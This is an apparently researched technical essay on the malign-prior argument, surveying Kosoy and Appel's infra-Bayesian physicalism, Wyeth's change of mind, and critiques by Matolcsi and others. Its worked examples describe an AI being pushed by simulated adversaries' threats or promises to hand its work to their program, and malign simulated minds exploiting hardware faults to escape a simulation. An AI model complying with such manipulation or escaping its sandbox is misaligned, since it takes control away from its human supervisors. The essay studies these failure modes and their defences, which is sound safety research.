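A program that an agent runs while thinking can also harm it. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can work out the design itself, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a rocket that reaches Neptune, but their design could also serve their own ends, for instance by including robots on board. The agent knows that the aliens are simulated on its own computer, so their influence doesn't depend on making it doubt which universe it is in.

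Some programs could do damage before they return an answer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers an agent certain that running a program never has side effects. Such an agent might simulate a malign mind that exploits a hardware fault and escapes from the simulation. Kosoy calls such a mind a non-Cartesian daemon, because it bypasses the action and observation channels through which a Cartesian agent interacts with the world.

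Dropping bridge rules gives no protection here. The agent may have correct beliefs about physics and its own location, assign the malign simulators a probability of 10^(−18), and still run a dangerous program because it looks useful. The agreement conjecture doesn't help either, since the user may be just as unaware of the danger as the AI.

Kosoy proposes to treat the danger as a question about the side effects of computation. The AI should start with a prior on which the vast majority of programs are harmless but a few may not be. It has to be cautious enough not to run just anything, yet willing to run enough programs to learn from them. She expects this balance to be easier to find on a computer that engineers have hardened against attack. A malign agent could also arise in the shortcuts that a practical AI uses to search for hypotheses. Kosoy's answer is to require a mathematical guarantee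 that the core algorithm converges to the right hypothesis, which leaves the programs on the external computer as the main concern. For those, she suggests that the AI slightly randomize the code each time it runs, which would make it harder for a program to exploit the hardware through an exact sequence of instructions.

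## The case that the remedy is unnecessary or misdirected

Kosoy and Appel's two changes are worth their complexity only if the Solomonoff reasoner is mistaken to believe in simulators. Cole Wyeth used to think it was not mistaken. He considered the Solomonoff prior a sound standard for belief, so its probabilities should track reality. On this view, if the prior gives a high probability to living in a simulation whose owners will interfere, people should expect interference too, because they would be following a good argument and would not be under attack.

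### Whether belief in simulators is a mistake

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why Wyeth partly gave up this view. He had thought that the simulators gain nothing on the bridge rule, because they have to single out one planet in the real reasoner's universe, just as an honest program does. Sam Eisenstat and others persuaded him at a conference that the two tasks differ. A Solomonoff reasoner does not assume that it is running on a computer. Its prior allows for observations from the inside of a star or from a dust cloud, so it is surprised to find that they come from sensors on a robot. The simulators care only about decision makers, so they never consider stars and dust clouds.

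This surprise is unreasonable, because anything that makes inferences about our universe is part of it. The reasoner could have known this before its first observation, but its prior leaves it out, which benefits the simulators. Wyeth compares the result to an argument for intelligent design, which he shortens to "I think, therefore God exists." Someone who thinks of his mind as separate from the physical world finds it remarkable that he is a conscious being and not a rock, and concludes that a conscious creator must have wanted him to exist.

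He also found a limit on what the simulators gain. Intelligent life spreads all over Adversaria, so a program that contains Adversaria's physics needs few further bits to define intelligence. A benign program could include that physics only to define intelligence, then use the definition to point to the inhabited parts of Predictoria. Pointing to our planet therefore cannot take many more bits than specifying Adversaria's physics.

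Wei Dai, replying to an earlier post of Wyeth's, proposed a version in which the simulators rely on making many replicas instead of on a shorter bridge rule. In this version, both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. The inhabitants of Adversaria build a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. A program that picks out one replica is about as long as a program that picks out the original, so Wei Dai concludes that the replicas together receive far more probability than the original. The simulators can also scrap each replica after interfering with it and build a new one that matches the real history so far, so the replicas' share of the probability need not fall over time.

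Wyeth argues that a trillion simulated replicas together carry about as much weight as one. A program has to specify a particular replica, and singling one out of 10^12 takes about 40 bits. This reduces each replica's weight by a factor of about 2^(−40), and 10^12 × 2^(−40) is about 1.

A program must also specify when the simulators interfere. Few moments have short descriptions, and those that do become rarer as history goes on. A reasoner that passes many of them unharmed should conclude that it is not in a simulation of this kind. However, Wyeth admits that this protection builds up very slowly. 32 bits are enough to name any one of the roughly 3 billion seconds in a century.

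Kosoy treats the belief as a mistake for a different reason. A critic asked whether she would believe in the simulators herself if she studied metacosmology long enough. If so, she would seem to be on the simulators' side, and if not, it was unclear why an intelligent AI would believe in them. She answered that it depends on who is reasoning, as it did for Cartesian Alice and Bob. In her parable, the Holy One has good grounds for believing in simulators, and a milkmaid in the same world has much weaker ones. People who follow the advice to give the simulators as much weight as they have in the prior would therefore have to treat them differently depending on their own situation.

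A defender of Wyeth's old view could accept this. If simulators have made many copies of the Holy One and none of the milkmaid, the two are asking different questions about themselves, and both may be right. But the milkmaid would still not want the Holy One to run her world based on its belief. The disagreement is dangerous for her even if neither of them is wrong, which is why Kosoy wants a theorem showing that an AI and its user would come to agree.

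Philosophers have separately debated how much credence we should give to living in a simulation. In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that it should be negligible even before any evidence comes in. He compares simulations to a world just like ours until tomorrow, when everything turns into plum jam. Such worlds fit all our evidence and are at least as numerous as regular worlds, so only a low prior can exclude them. David Chalmers has argued that beliefs about tables and trees could be true inside a simulation. Schwarz replies that the simulation would still add an unobserved layer of reality, which we have no more reason to believe in than angels who fill a café without ever interacting with ordinary matter.

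The usual argument for believing that we live in a simulation is that if most beings with experiences like ours are simulated, each of us probably is too. Schwarz thinks such reasoning undermines itself, and uses Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance when matter fluctuates, to show this. Suppose physics predicts far more Boltzmann brains with our experiences than ordinary people. If each of us is equally likely to be any of these beings, then P(Boltzmann | physics) is high. But our physics includes the fact that we live on a planet, which is false if we are Boltzmann brains, so P(physics | Boltzmann) = 0. Both can hold only if P(physics) = 0, which removes our reason to believe in Boltzmann brains. Schwarz therefore rejects the assumption that each of us is equally likely to be any being with our experiences. He concedes that if Chalmers is right about tables and trees, belief in a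 simulation may be coherent, though he still finds it implausible.

If Schwarz is right, a prior that becomes almost certain of a simulation is defective, as Kosoy says. His argument also suggests giving simulation hypotheses a low prior, which is a more direct remedy than hers. This would be hard with the Solomonoff prior, because it weighs programs by their length and nothing labels a program as a simulation. An extra layer of reality adds nothing to a program's length if it arises during a long computation. Schwarz adds that most simulations would produce poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours, and that we know nothing about the aims of whoever runs them. These points have less force against Christiano's argument, which concerns simulators with a motive to copy our observations exactly.

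### Whether a fixed cost matters

Solomonoff's guarantee seems to make bridge rules a minor problem, because a bridge rule takes a fixed number of bits. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves, noting that a Solomonoff reasoner makes only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes before it predicts as well as any thousand-bit program. A single camera frame contains far more data than that. They also grant that the bridge rule is small compared with a complete description of the universe's state.

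One reply is that practical learners do worse than Solomonoff's bound suggests. In Thompson sampling, a standard method, the learner draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it. In one well-known bound, the time needed to reach a given level of regret grows with the square of the entropy, which is roughly the number of bits the learner has to find out. An increase from 300 to 500 bits would nearly triple the time. The delay can be much worse if an agent gets a reward only when it enters the right password of n binary digits. The password adds just n bits to the true hypothesis, but finding it can take 2^n attempts, or about a million if n is 20. A predictor that expects every attempt to fail would be wrong only once in that time, so a bound on prediction errors is a poor guide to how soon the agent earns a reward.

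Bridge rules are probably unlike the password, which is an extreme case because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one. A wrong bridge rule leads to errors in frame after frame, so the learner can correct it quickly.

Kosoy and Appel's other reply concerns errors that are rare but serious. Observation soon eliminates the hypotheses that predict badly. The few that remain agree about nearly everything, so the evidence that could separate them arrives slowly. If one of them is malign, the reasoner can't safely treat a 500-bit handicap for the truth as small, because it corresponds to odds of 2^500 to 1. Odds of this size also make a consensus rule unworkable for a Cartesian agent.

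The same dispute came up in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter prefers a version of Solomonoff induction that a computer could in principle run. It considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, and its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor in this class by at most that predictor's length in bits. The commenter thought this bound was reason enough to expect good behaviour. Another replied that the bound does not restrict when errors happen, so a program with aims could save its few errors for when they would best serve those aims. The time limit would also exclude our universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it takes far too much computation. The remaining programs would be shortcuts that happen to work, and nothing guarantees that they have no goals.

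The first commenter answered that science outside particle physics consists mostly of shortcuts, which is true, but the point about timing still holds. It matters only if some rival hypothesis matches the truth exactly until a decisive moment and avoids most of the bridge rule's complexity penalty. Otherwise, the reasoner incurs that penalty once and the objection is correct. The decisive moment must also involve something irreversible, since a reasoner that can undo its mistakes can easily tolerate a few hundred bits' worth of them.

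### Whether a Cartesian agent could learn physicalism

The Solomonoff prior contains every computable hypothesis, so a sceptic may expect it to contain physicalism. Kosoy and Appel agree that for a selfish agent (one that cares only about its own observations), physicalism is equivalent to a Cartesian theory with a peculiar prior. Kosoy told Filan that moving to physicalism is "similar to having a better prior".

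Let Q be this prior and K(Q) the length of the shortest program that computes it. Up to a constant factor, the Solomonoff prior M satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(Q)) Q(x)

for every string of observations x. A Solomonoff reasoner's total surprise can therefore exceed that of a reasoner using Q by at most about K(Q) bits. If K(Q) were small, AIXI would soon predict about as well as a physicalist, and nobody would need a new theory.

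Kosoy and Appel reply that K(Q) is not small. A physicalist agent looks for its own code G in the universe, so a program that computes Q has to contain G. The program must also contain the agent's loss function to deal with universes that hold several copies of the agent. AIXI has no finite source code, so it has no such program among its hypotheses.

A computable agent has a finite G, but Kosoy and Appel's measure of intelligence implies that a capable agent's G is long. The measure is −log P, where P is the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent. If random policies are drawn from a Solomonoff-like prior, the agent's own policy has a probability of at least about 2^(−K(G)), so P is at least that high and the agent's intelligence cannot be much higher than K(G). An agent with an intelligence of a million bits must therefore have a program of about a million bits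 or more, and as a Cartesian it would give physicalism a prior of roughly 2^(−1,000,000). It might learn physicalism eventually, but a malign hypothesis of 400 bits would start with a vastly higher prior.

The penalty also applies in the other direction, because translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms requires G too. An intelligent physicalist therefore considers it very improbable that a fixed boundary separates it from the world. Kosoy and Appel suggest that designers could measure the length of hypotheses relative to the agent's own source code, so that a reference to G would add almost no length. For selfish agents, this might leave neither view at a disadvantage and allow Cartesian algorithms to reason like physicalists. That is a substantial concession to the sceptic, since the practical remedy would then be a different way of measuring simplicity. Kosoy and Appel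 still think that anyone analysing such an agent would need the physicalist theory.

The argument about intelligence also assumes unlimited computing power. If time is limited, an intelligent agent need not have a long program, and Kosoy and Appel can only suggest that the number of states the translation requires might impose a similar penalty. Kosoy concedes that agents with such limits might learn physicalism with the help of a computer, through a hypothesis that is itself a small physicalist reasoner. They would predict less well than a physicalist design, because the small reasoner has to run on less computing power than the whole agent.

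She speculates that people may do physics in this way, which might explain why science took so long to develop and why people resisted giving up the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. If she is right, human history shows that Cartesian minds can learn physicalism, but not that the small reasoner's own goals would be safe.

### Whether simpler tools would do

Some critics would leave the agent's beliefs as they are and change how it makes decisions. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that an agent should refuse on principle to do what simulators want. Simulators who expected a refusal would have no reason to simulate it, so the agent could conclude that it is probably not in a simulation. Another commenter objected that the agent must first have a model of its situation, which comes from the prior the simulators have influenced. To the agent, a malign hypothesis is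 simply a belief that most actions will end badly. The proposal might still work with a precise definition of what the simulators would do if the agent's policy were different, but nobody in the discussion had one.

One of Kosoy's critics suggested training an AI to dislike rethinking its whole picture of the world because of arguments about simulations, so that it would stop and ask its supervisors whenever it was about to do so. Kosoy could imagine something of this kind but did not think it would be easy. The critic also doubted that programmers will be able to choose how an AI forms its hypotheses, because human genes do not seem to specify one kind of bridge rule over another, and whatever bridge rules people use emerge from learning. Kosoy answered that the particular code programmers write works better for some hypotheses than for others, so they influence the hypotheses whether they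 mean to or not.

David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent more than three months studying the theory with Kosoy as his mentor, published a mostly critical assessment in 2023. He found definitions, conjectures and a great deal of theory-building, but very few useful properties proved for infra-Bayesian agents that could not also be proved for AIXI. He had expected the formulas to solve a large part of the problems that the introductions described. The theory also did not deal with traps or slow learning. He did not find this surprising, since only two people had worked on the theory for a few years, but he advised newcomers to try their own approach before studying Kosoy's.

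Matolcsi's technical companion piece, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, questions one of the theory's main motivations, the example of the even and odd bits. A Bayesian with a few hypotheses can fail to learn the rule for the even bits, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction, suitably normalized, learns that every even bit is 0, even if no computer could generate the odd bits. Matolcsi describes the case where the even bits are random, with a fixed probability of being 1, as an open question. The ideal reasoner thus has less trouble with the example than a computable one, which can consider only a limited set of hypotheses.

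Matolcsi does find an improvement for such limited learners. He describes a classical learner that makes a serious mistake every turn for as long as its observations are 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by any square larger than 1) and 0 everywhere else. If all its hypotheses make this pattern very unlikely, the learner can have low expected regret and still fail completely in a world that produces the pattern.

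An infra-Bayesian can exclude this failure with a hypothesis that describes only part of the pattern, namely that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0 and the other positions may hold anything. Suppose the agent loses as much from a 1 as from a mistake. Murphy, the imagined adversary, could then put a 1 at two thirds of the positions. Following the square-free pattern would reduce the share of 1s to about 61 percent, but Murphy would accept that to cause a mistake every turn. A learner with this weakness would therefore have high regret against the partial hypothesis, so a successful infra-Bayesian learner cannot have the weakness. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can say how many partial hypotheses an agent would need in the real world.

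Matolcsi also found failures that infra-Bayesianism does not remove. Suppose the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long reward if the agent first spends many turns on an action that loses reward. The promise is false, and when it fails, a new message contains an apology and another promise. With a sufficiently contrived prior, both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents will keep falling for this over a considerable part of their lives. The infra-Bayesian agent reasons that an adversary free to choose the observations would have used them to do direct harm. It can therefore explain the message only by a law that forces the adversary to send it and to keep the promise. He thinks a prior favouring simple hypotheses might prevent this for both kinds of agent.

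His other example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One day it has more good luck than any of its hypotheses can explain. After that, low regret guarantees nothing about what it does next, so it might touch the stove. Kosoy replied that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. To rule the behaviour out, she proposed a stricter condition, which requires the agent's policy to remain the best one when a little noise is added to the world. She then noticed that two hypotheses can both be true even though no single policy is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never exclude some hidden benefit.

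In the discussion of Matolcsi's assessment, a commenter complained that infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem only by attaching an infinite reward to the cases it wants to ignore, and that it would be simpler to cross those cases out. The later form of the theory drops the infinite reward. Kosoy answered that what matters is whether an agent can learn to act well. In some repeated games against a predictor, an ordinary reinforcement learner never reaches the best possible reward, but an infra-Bayesian learner provably does, as long as the outcome does not depend on what it would do in situations that never arise.

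The theory has also gained results since 2023. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extends the most general known theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian learners, though with somewhat looser bounds. Its algorithm forms beliefs much like Garrabrant induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The paper answers part of Matolcsi's complaint about missing theorems, but it concerns learning in general, not simulators.

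Matolcsi accepted that physicalism avoids Christiano's particular argument, but pointed out that few people had looked for other arguments that might convince a physicalist agent that it is in a simulation. He also saw no reason why a theory of simplicity had to use infra-Bayesian beliefs. Kosoy answers that an agent inside the universe always faces nonrealizability, so any theory of such agents must handle it. That makes some treatment of incomplete hypotheses necessary, but it does not show that hers is the only one that would work.

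Matolcsi's broadest doubt is whether theories of ideal agents help with real ones. Napoleon loosely approximated an ideal reasoner, since he had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but Matolcsi doubts that understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would have helped British generals predict his movements. He expects the first dangerous AI systems to be collections of rough heuristics too, no closer to the ideal than Napoleon was. Kosoy hopes that researchers will either build AI on principles they understand or learn enough about deep learning to see in what sense it approximates an ideal agent.

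## Whether worst-case beliefs alone stop a malign hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel's case against the simulators depends mostly on physicalism, which removes the bridge rule. Infra-Bayesianism alone does not stop a malign hypothesis that has most of the weight. The published theory takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and then averages over hypotheses with ordinary weights, so the malign one still determines what the agent does. An agent that also took the worst case over hypotheses would ignore promises, but the simulators could control it with threats. These conclusions are inferences from Kosoy and Appel's definitions, not theorems of theirs, and they rest on an illustrative example with invented numbers.

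### Where an agent can leave probabilities open

Imprecision can enter inside a single hypothesis, across hypotheses, or in beliefs about what programs output.

Inside a hypothesis, worst-case belief takes the form of a credal set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a simple case, a row of slot machines. Each machine has a fixed credal set over possible outcomes. The learner does not know these sets at first, but does know a class of hypotheses about which machine has which set. The definitions do not exclude a malign hypothesis, because a program that predicts every observation is a credal set with one member.

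Imprecision across hypotheses would mean that the agent assigns no single probability to the true hypothesis relative to the malign one. Kosoy explained to Filan that the published theory instead uses an ordinary prior over hypotheses. She has elsewhere mentioned a generalization in which the prior is itself a credal set, with an ordinary prior at one extreme and a worst case over all hypotheses at the other.

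Physicalism uses imprecision about the outputs of programs because the bridge transform needs it to determine which programs the universe runs. The physicalist agent then averages over its hypotheses with prior weights ζ_i, as the Cartesian agent does.

The weights remain even if the agent merges all its sets into one. Suppose that it has only two hypotheses, a true one with credal set C_T and weight t, and a malign one with credal set C_M and weight 1 − t. The merged set is

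{tP + (1 − t)Q : P in C_T, Q in C_M}.

Murphy chooses P and Q, but t is the same in every member of the set. A worst case over hypotheses would need a larger set, in which t can take any value from 0 to 1.

### Comply, refuse or defer

Suppose that the simulators want an AI to hand its work over to a program of theirs. The AI can comply, refuse, or defer to its human supervisors, who are competent but slow. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each hypothesis contains a single distribution:

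| Hypothesis | Comply | Refuse | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Malign | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both hypotheses have predicted every observation correctly so far, so their weights are still in the original proportion. An agent that follows the published theory assigns these values:

V(comply) = 0.05t + 1 × (1 − t) = 1 − 0.95t

V(refuse) = 0.9t

V(defer) = 0.8

Complying is best if t is below 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Deferring is best from there up to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and refusing is best above that. An ordinary Bayesian would switch at the same points.

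At illustrative Cartesian odds of 2^100 to 1 in favour of the simulation, t is about 10^(−30) and the agent complies. At illustrative physicalist odds of 2^60 to 1 against it, t is almost exactly 1 and the agent refuses. The agent uses the same decision rule in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the odds.

The more elaborate parts of infra-Bayesianism do not change this result. Aryal and colleagues point out that the theory does more than apply credal sets directly, because each a-measure also has an offset, which records the reward expected in the cases that did not occur. But the offset is the same for all three actions the agent can now choose, so it cancels out when the agent compares them.

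### What credal sets inside a hypothesis change

Wider credal sets can help the truth in one respect. Suppose the agent has observed 20 bits that no honest model it has the computing power to run could predict, and that a malign rival predicted them all. A Bayesian whose honest model treats those bits as fair coin tosses must multiply the odds of that model by 2^(−20), or about one in a million. If t started at 0.6, it falls to about 0.0000014, so the Bayesian complies.

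The infra-Bayesian's honest hypothesis allows the 20 bits to be anything. One member of its credal set gave the observed bits a probability of 1, and Murphy can choose that member, so the agent can't dismiss the harm of complying as a one-in-a-million event. It still weighs the two hypotheses at 0.6 and 0.4, and defers. An honest model therefore loses no weight for leaving unpredictable details open. This removes one advantage that a more detailed malign hypothesis might have, but not the advantage in prior weight that comes from avoiding a bridge rule.

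Wider sets can also help the simulators, because the agent judges each action by the worst case a hypothesis allows, and a vague hypothesis allows worse cases. Suppose the agent's honest model is too coarse to guarantee more than 0.5 for refusing and 0.4 for deferring, while the malign hypothesis still predicts exactly 1 for complying. The agent then complies until t reaches about 0.36, compared with 0.21 before.

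The agent may also be unsure what the simulators want, because their decision is the output of an enormous computation that the agent cannot run. If it has Knightian uncertainty about this output, the malign hypothesis becomes a set that includes simulators who reward compliance and simulators who punish it. Complying and refusing then both have a worst-case value of 0 under that hypothesis. If deferring is still worth 0.8, complying is worth 0.05t overall, refusing 0.9t and deferring 0.8, so the agent never complies, whatever the value of t.

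This protection lasts only until the agent works out the simulators' aims through metacosmology. The agent then no longer has a reason to leave the output open, and the malign hypothesis goes back to assigning 1 to complying and 0 to refusing.

### The worst case over both hypotheses

Now suppose the agent also takes the worst case over the two hypotheses, without weighting them. Complying has a worst case of 0.05, refusing has a worst case of 0, and deferring is worth 0.8 under both, so the agent always defers. If the true hypothesis holds, it loses 0.1 compared with refusing, which seems a small loss in exchange for safety, even at odds of 2^100 to 1 in favour of the simulation.

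But the simulators control the 0.8 for deferring under the malign hypothesis, because they decide what happens in their simulation if the AI calls its supervisors. If they choose to destroy everything valuable in that case, deferring is worth 0 under the malign hypothesis. The worst cases are then 0.05 for complying, 0 for refusing and 0 for deferring, so the maximin agent complies.

The weighted agent does better here. It values refusing at 0.9t and complying at 1 − 0.95t, so it refuses whenever t is above about 0.54. The maximin agent complies even if t is 0.999999, because it ignores the weights. A physicalist agent that applied maximin across its hypotheses would lose everything it had gained by getting rid of bridge rules.

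Randomizing helps the maximin agent somewhat. If it can toss a coin whose result the simulators cannot predict, its best plan is to comply with probability 0.49 and refuse otherwise, which is worth about 0.49 under both hypotheses. But it still hands over its work about half the time, and one irreversible mistake may be enough for the simulators.

### Threats without promises

The simulators can drop the promise and rely on a threat alone. Suppose their hypothesis gives 0.05 for complying, which is what complying really yields, and 0 for anything else. Complying is now worth 0.05 to the weighted agent and refusing is still worth 0.9t, so it refuses whenever t is above 1/18, or about 0.056. The maximin agent complies at every value of t. Randomizing no longer helps, because any chance of refusing lowers the worst case.

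An agent that obeys a threat never learns whether it would have been carried out, but it would discover a broken promise after complying. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* notes that threats may therefore stay credible longer than promises.

Another rule from decision theory has the opposite weakness. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule looks at how far each action falls short of the best action under the same hypothesis, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under the pure threat, refusing falls short by at most 0.05, while complying falls short by 0.85 if the true hypothesis holds, so the agent refuses. But if the simulators also promise a utility of 1, refusing and deferring can each fall short by 1, and the agent complies. The results for all three versions are:

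| Malign hypothesis | Weighted average | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards compliance, punishes refusal | Complies if t < 0.21, refuses if t > 0.89, otherwise defers | Defers | Defers |
| Also punishes deferring | Complies if t < 0.54, otherwise refuses | Complies | Complies |
| Punishes everything but compliance, promises nothing | Complies if t < 0.056, otherwise refuses | Complies | Refuses |

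Kosoy has remarked that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses can depend on the agent's utility function. The two columns differ here because the example uses the same utilities for both rules.

The weighted agent has some protection because utilities are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with weight w can change the difference in expected utility between two actions by at most w. A simulation with a weight of 10^(−18) therefore can't change a decision in which the other hypotheses favour one action by 0.01. Without a bound, a large enough threat could change the decision, however improbable it was. One example, from the discussion of Wyeth's post, is an evil demon who threatens an astronomically large loss. Maximin makes an agent vulnerable to such demons even when utilities are bounded.

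Repeated experience would normally expose a false threat. The slot-machine player in Kosoy's thesis can try a machine, see a bad result and play again. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a similar learner that must also learn the credal sets by playing, and compares its reward with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. Guarantees for games like these do not cover a single irreversible choice. Kosoy told Filan that simple guarantees should be provable for a physicalist agent if it can run some experiment that reveals which universe it is in while losing almost nothing. The simulators' threat removes that condition, because the agent would have to refuse in order to find out, and the simulators have made refusing look as harmful as possible.

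### What a safe fallback must satisfy

Maximin over hypotheses protects the agent if the agent admits the true hypothesis and has a fallback worth more than 0.05 under every hypothesis it admits. Complying is worth 0.05 under the true hypothesis, so its worst case is at most 0.05. The fallback has a higher worst case, so the agent never complies, even if the fallback is not good.

An agent that admits every conceivable hypothesis has no such fallback, because for any action, including doing nothing, some possible universe has inhabitants who punish that action as severely as they can. Maximin then gives no reason to prefer one action to another, as in the meteor example. If the designers discard some hypotheses to avoid this paralysis, the threats that happen to remain determine what the agent does.

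Experiments with simpler learners also suggest that pessimism needs limits. Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme worst-case learning did more harm than good, according to Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent that they propose instead limits its pessimism to the more probable hypotheses and can hand decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it does the following:

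1. It lists its world-models from most to least probable and keeps them until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among the models it has kept.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what the mentor's policy would be worth in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if this figure exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Otherwise, it follows its own policy.

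The mentor's value in this procedure comes from one randomly drawn world, not from the worst case, so a single threat can't rule out deferring. But it can still make the agent comply most of the time. Suppose that the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, and the malign one has a weight of 0.1 and predicts punishment for both refusing and deferring. With β at 0.95, the agent keeps both models, and its best worst-case policy is to comply, which is worth 0.05. With probability 0.9, it draws the true model, under which the mentor's value is 0.8. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the gap of 0.75 exceeds it with probability 0.375. The agent therefore defers with probability 0.9 × 0.375, or about 0.34, and complies the rest of the time.

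Greater pessimism can fix this. Suppose β is high enough that the agent also keeps a third model, which matches the true one except that complying brings 0. Refusing now has a worst case of 0 under the malign hypothesis, and complying has a worst case of 0 under the third model, so the agent always defers to the mentor. If the mentor refuses and nothing terrible happens, this falsifies the malign hypothesis and the agent discards it. The two remaining models both give 0.9 for refusing, so the agent can refuse without help next time.

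Cohen and Hutter prove a general result of this kind. For any event in a chosen class that has never happened, an agent with a suitable set of models and a high enough β will, with probability as close to 1 as the designers like, never be the first to cause it. The agent's performance also approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls towards 0. They note that Kosoy proved a related result in 2019, a regret bound for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the truth.

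These results require the true environment to be among the agent's models, which is the assumption infra-Bayesianism was meant to remove. They also require the real rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The ideal agent is also intractable to compute. Replacing the individual models with credal sets might remove the first requirement, but that would need new proofs.

### Restrictions that could restore protection

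One possible restriction is to exclude every hypothesis under which deferring is worth less than, say, 0.5. Deferring would then satisfy the condition for a safe fallback, and no threat could make complying the maximin choice. But the agent would be certain that deferring to its supervisors is never disastrous, which is false in some emergencies. It would be certain of this even if impostors had replaced the supervisors. Neither Kosoy nor Cohen and Hutter propose this restriction, though Cohen and Hutter give deferring a special status in the agent's decision procedure rather than in its beliefs.

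Designers could instead restrict the weights by using the generalization in which the prior is a credal set. Suppose the agent is sure only that t, the weight on the true hypothesis, lies between a and 1. If the malign hypothesis punishes both refusing and deferring, complying has a worst case of 0.05, at t = 1, and refusing has one of 0.9a, at t = a. The agent therefore refuses if a is above 1/18, so a minimum weight of 6 percent on the true hypothesis is enough even if the simulators promise a utility of 1. The weighted agent needed 54 percent because a promised utility raises an average more than it raises a worst case.

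Kosoy mentioned imprecise priors as a way to measure learning, not as a defence against simulators. The defence also depends on where the minimum weight on the true hypothesis comes from. If the prior gives that hypothesis a weight of 10^(−30), designers can't declare a minimum of 6 percent, because they don't know which hypothesis is true. They need a prior that gives it a reasonable weight without their having to identify it, which physicalism is supposed to provide.

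Kosoy and Appel propose a threshold as the restriction. Their consensus rule discards hypotheses that are too improbable and asks a person when the remaining ones disagree. As in Cohen and Hutter's design, the simulators can't prevent the question by penalizing it, because the rule never calculates the value of asking. But a threshold works only if the true hypothesis passes it. Cohen and Hutter's agent is certain to keep the true hypothesis if β is at least 1 − t. For that guarantee at odds of 2^100 to 1 against the truth, β would have to be within 2^(−100) of 1, and the agent would then also keep a vast number of other improbable hypotheses.

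One of Kosoy's critics estimated that thresholds fail once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 percent of the probability. On this estimate, thresholds work only if the true hypothesis's description is at most about 30 bits longer than the malign one's. The critic doubted that removing bridge rules would bring the two lengths that close. Kosoy replied by asking what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not.

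## What the changes cost in performance and in permitted values

Worst-case beliefs and physicalism have drawbacks whether or not any simulators exist. An agent with worst-case beliefs can earn less reward in worlds that are more favorable than it assumes, and its decisions can be very hard to compute. The first version of physicalism restricts the agent's values, which cannot rank any life as worse than not existing.

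### A lower bar for success

An infra-Bayesian learner can have no regret and still get less reward than the best policy for the actual environment, because its regret compares it only with a worst case. A richer set of hypotheses can narrow this gap.

Suppose a learner plays two slot machines for 1,000 rounds. Its only hypothesis is that machine A pays out with probability at least 0.5 in every round, while machine B may do anything. In fact, A pays out with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.9. The hypothesis guarantees at least 500 payouts on average to someone who always plays A. The learner always plays A and collects about 600, so it has no regret relative to that guarantee. Someone who knew both probabilities would have played B and collected about 900.

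A second hypothesis can raise the bar. Let it state that B pays out with a probability of at least 0.8, while A may do anything. Both hypotheses are now true, since each describes only part of the world. Over T rounds, the regret of a policy π against a hypothesis M is

REG(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of (T·V_M − expected total reward of π in θ),

where V_M is the best worst-case value per round under M. The actual machines are among the environments that the second hypothesis allows. A learner with low regret against both hypotheses must therefore collect nearly 800 payouts. In general, as *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* notes, such a learner's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest worst-case value among all the true hypotheses. The loss that remains depends on how many of the world's regularities the hypotheses capture.

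Theorists who study adversarial environments usually measure regret against a stricter benchmark, the reward of the best single action in hindsight. When an "action" is a policy for a long episode, this benchmark can be unattainable. For some families of problems, regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Measuring regret against the worst-case value avoids this result, and Kosoy describes this "weaker notion of regret" as a tradeoff for making fewer assumptions about the world.

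### How fast a learner can reach the bar

Kosoy's master's thesis gives a bound on this regret for bandit problems in which the arms (the available actions) have unknown credal sets. In every round, the learner chooses an arm, and an adversary who sees the history and this choice picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner then sees an outcome drawn from the distribution and calculates its reward.

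In one of her examples, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The residents make a constant average number of leisure trips but switch between beach and cinema for reasons nobody can model, which may include the lights themselves. A hypothesis specifies the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, but leaves the split between beach and cinema open. The learner can find light settings that keep waiting times low for the worst split. Standard methods for stochastic bandits fail here because the split varies unpredictably. Standard adversarial methods fail because there are infinitely many settings, and a small change in one of them may abruptly change what drivers do.

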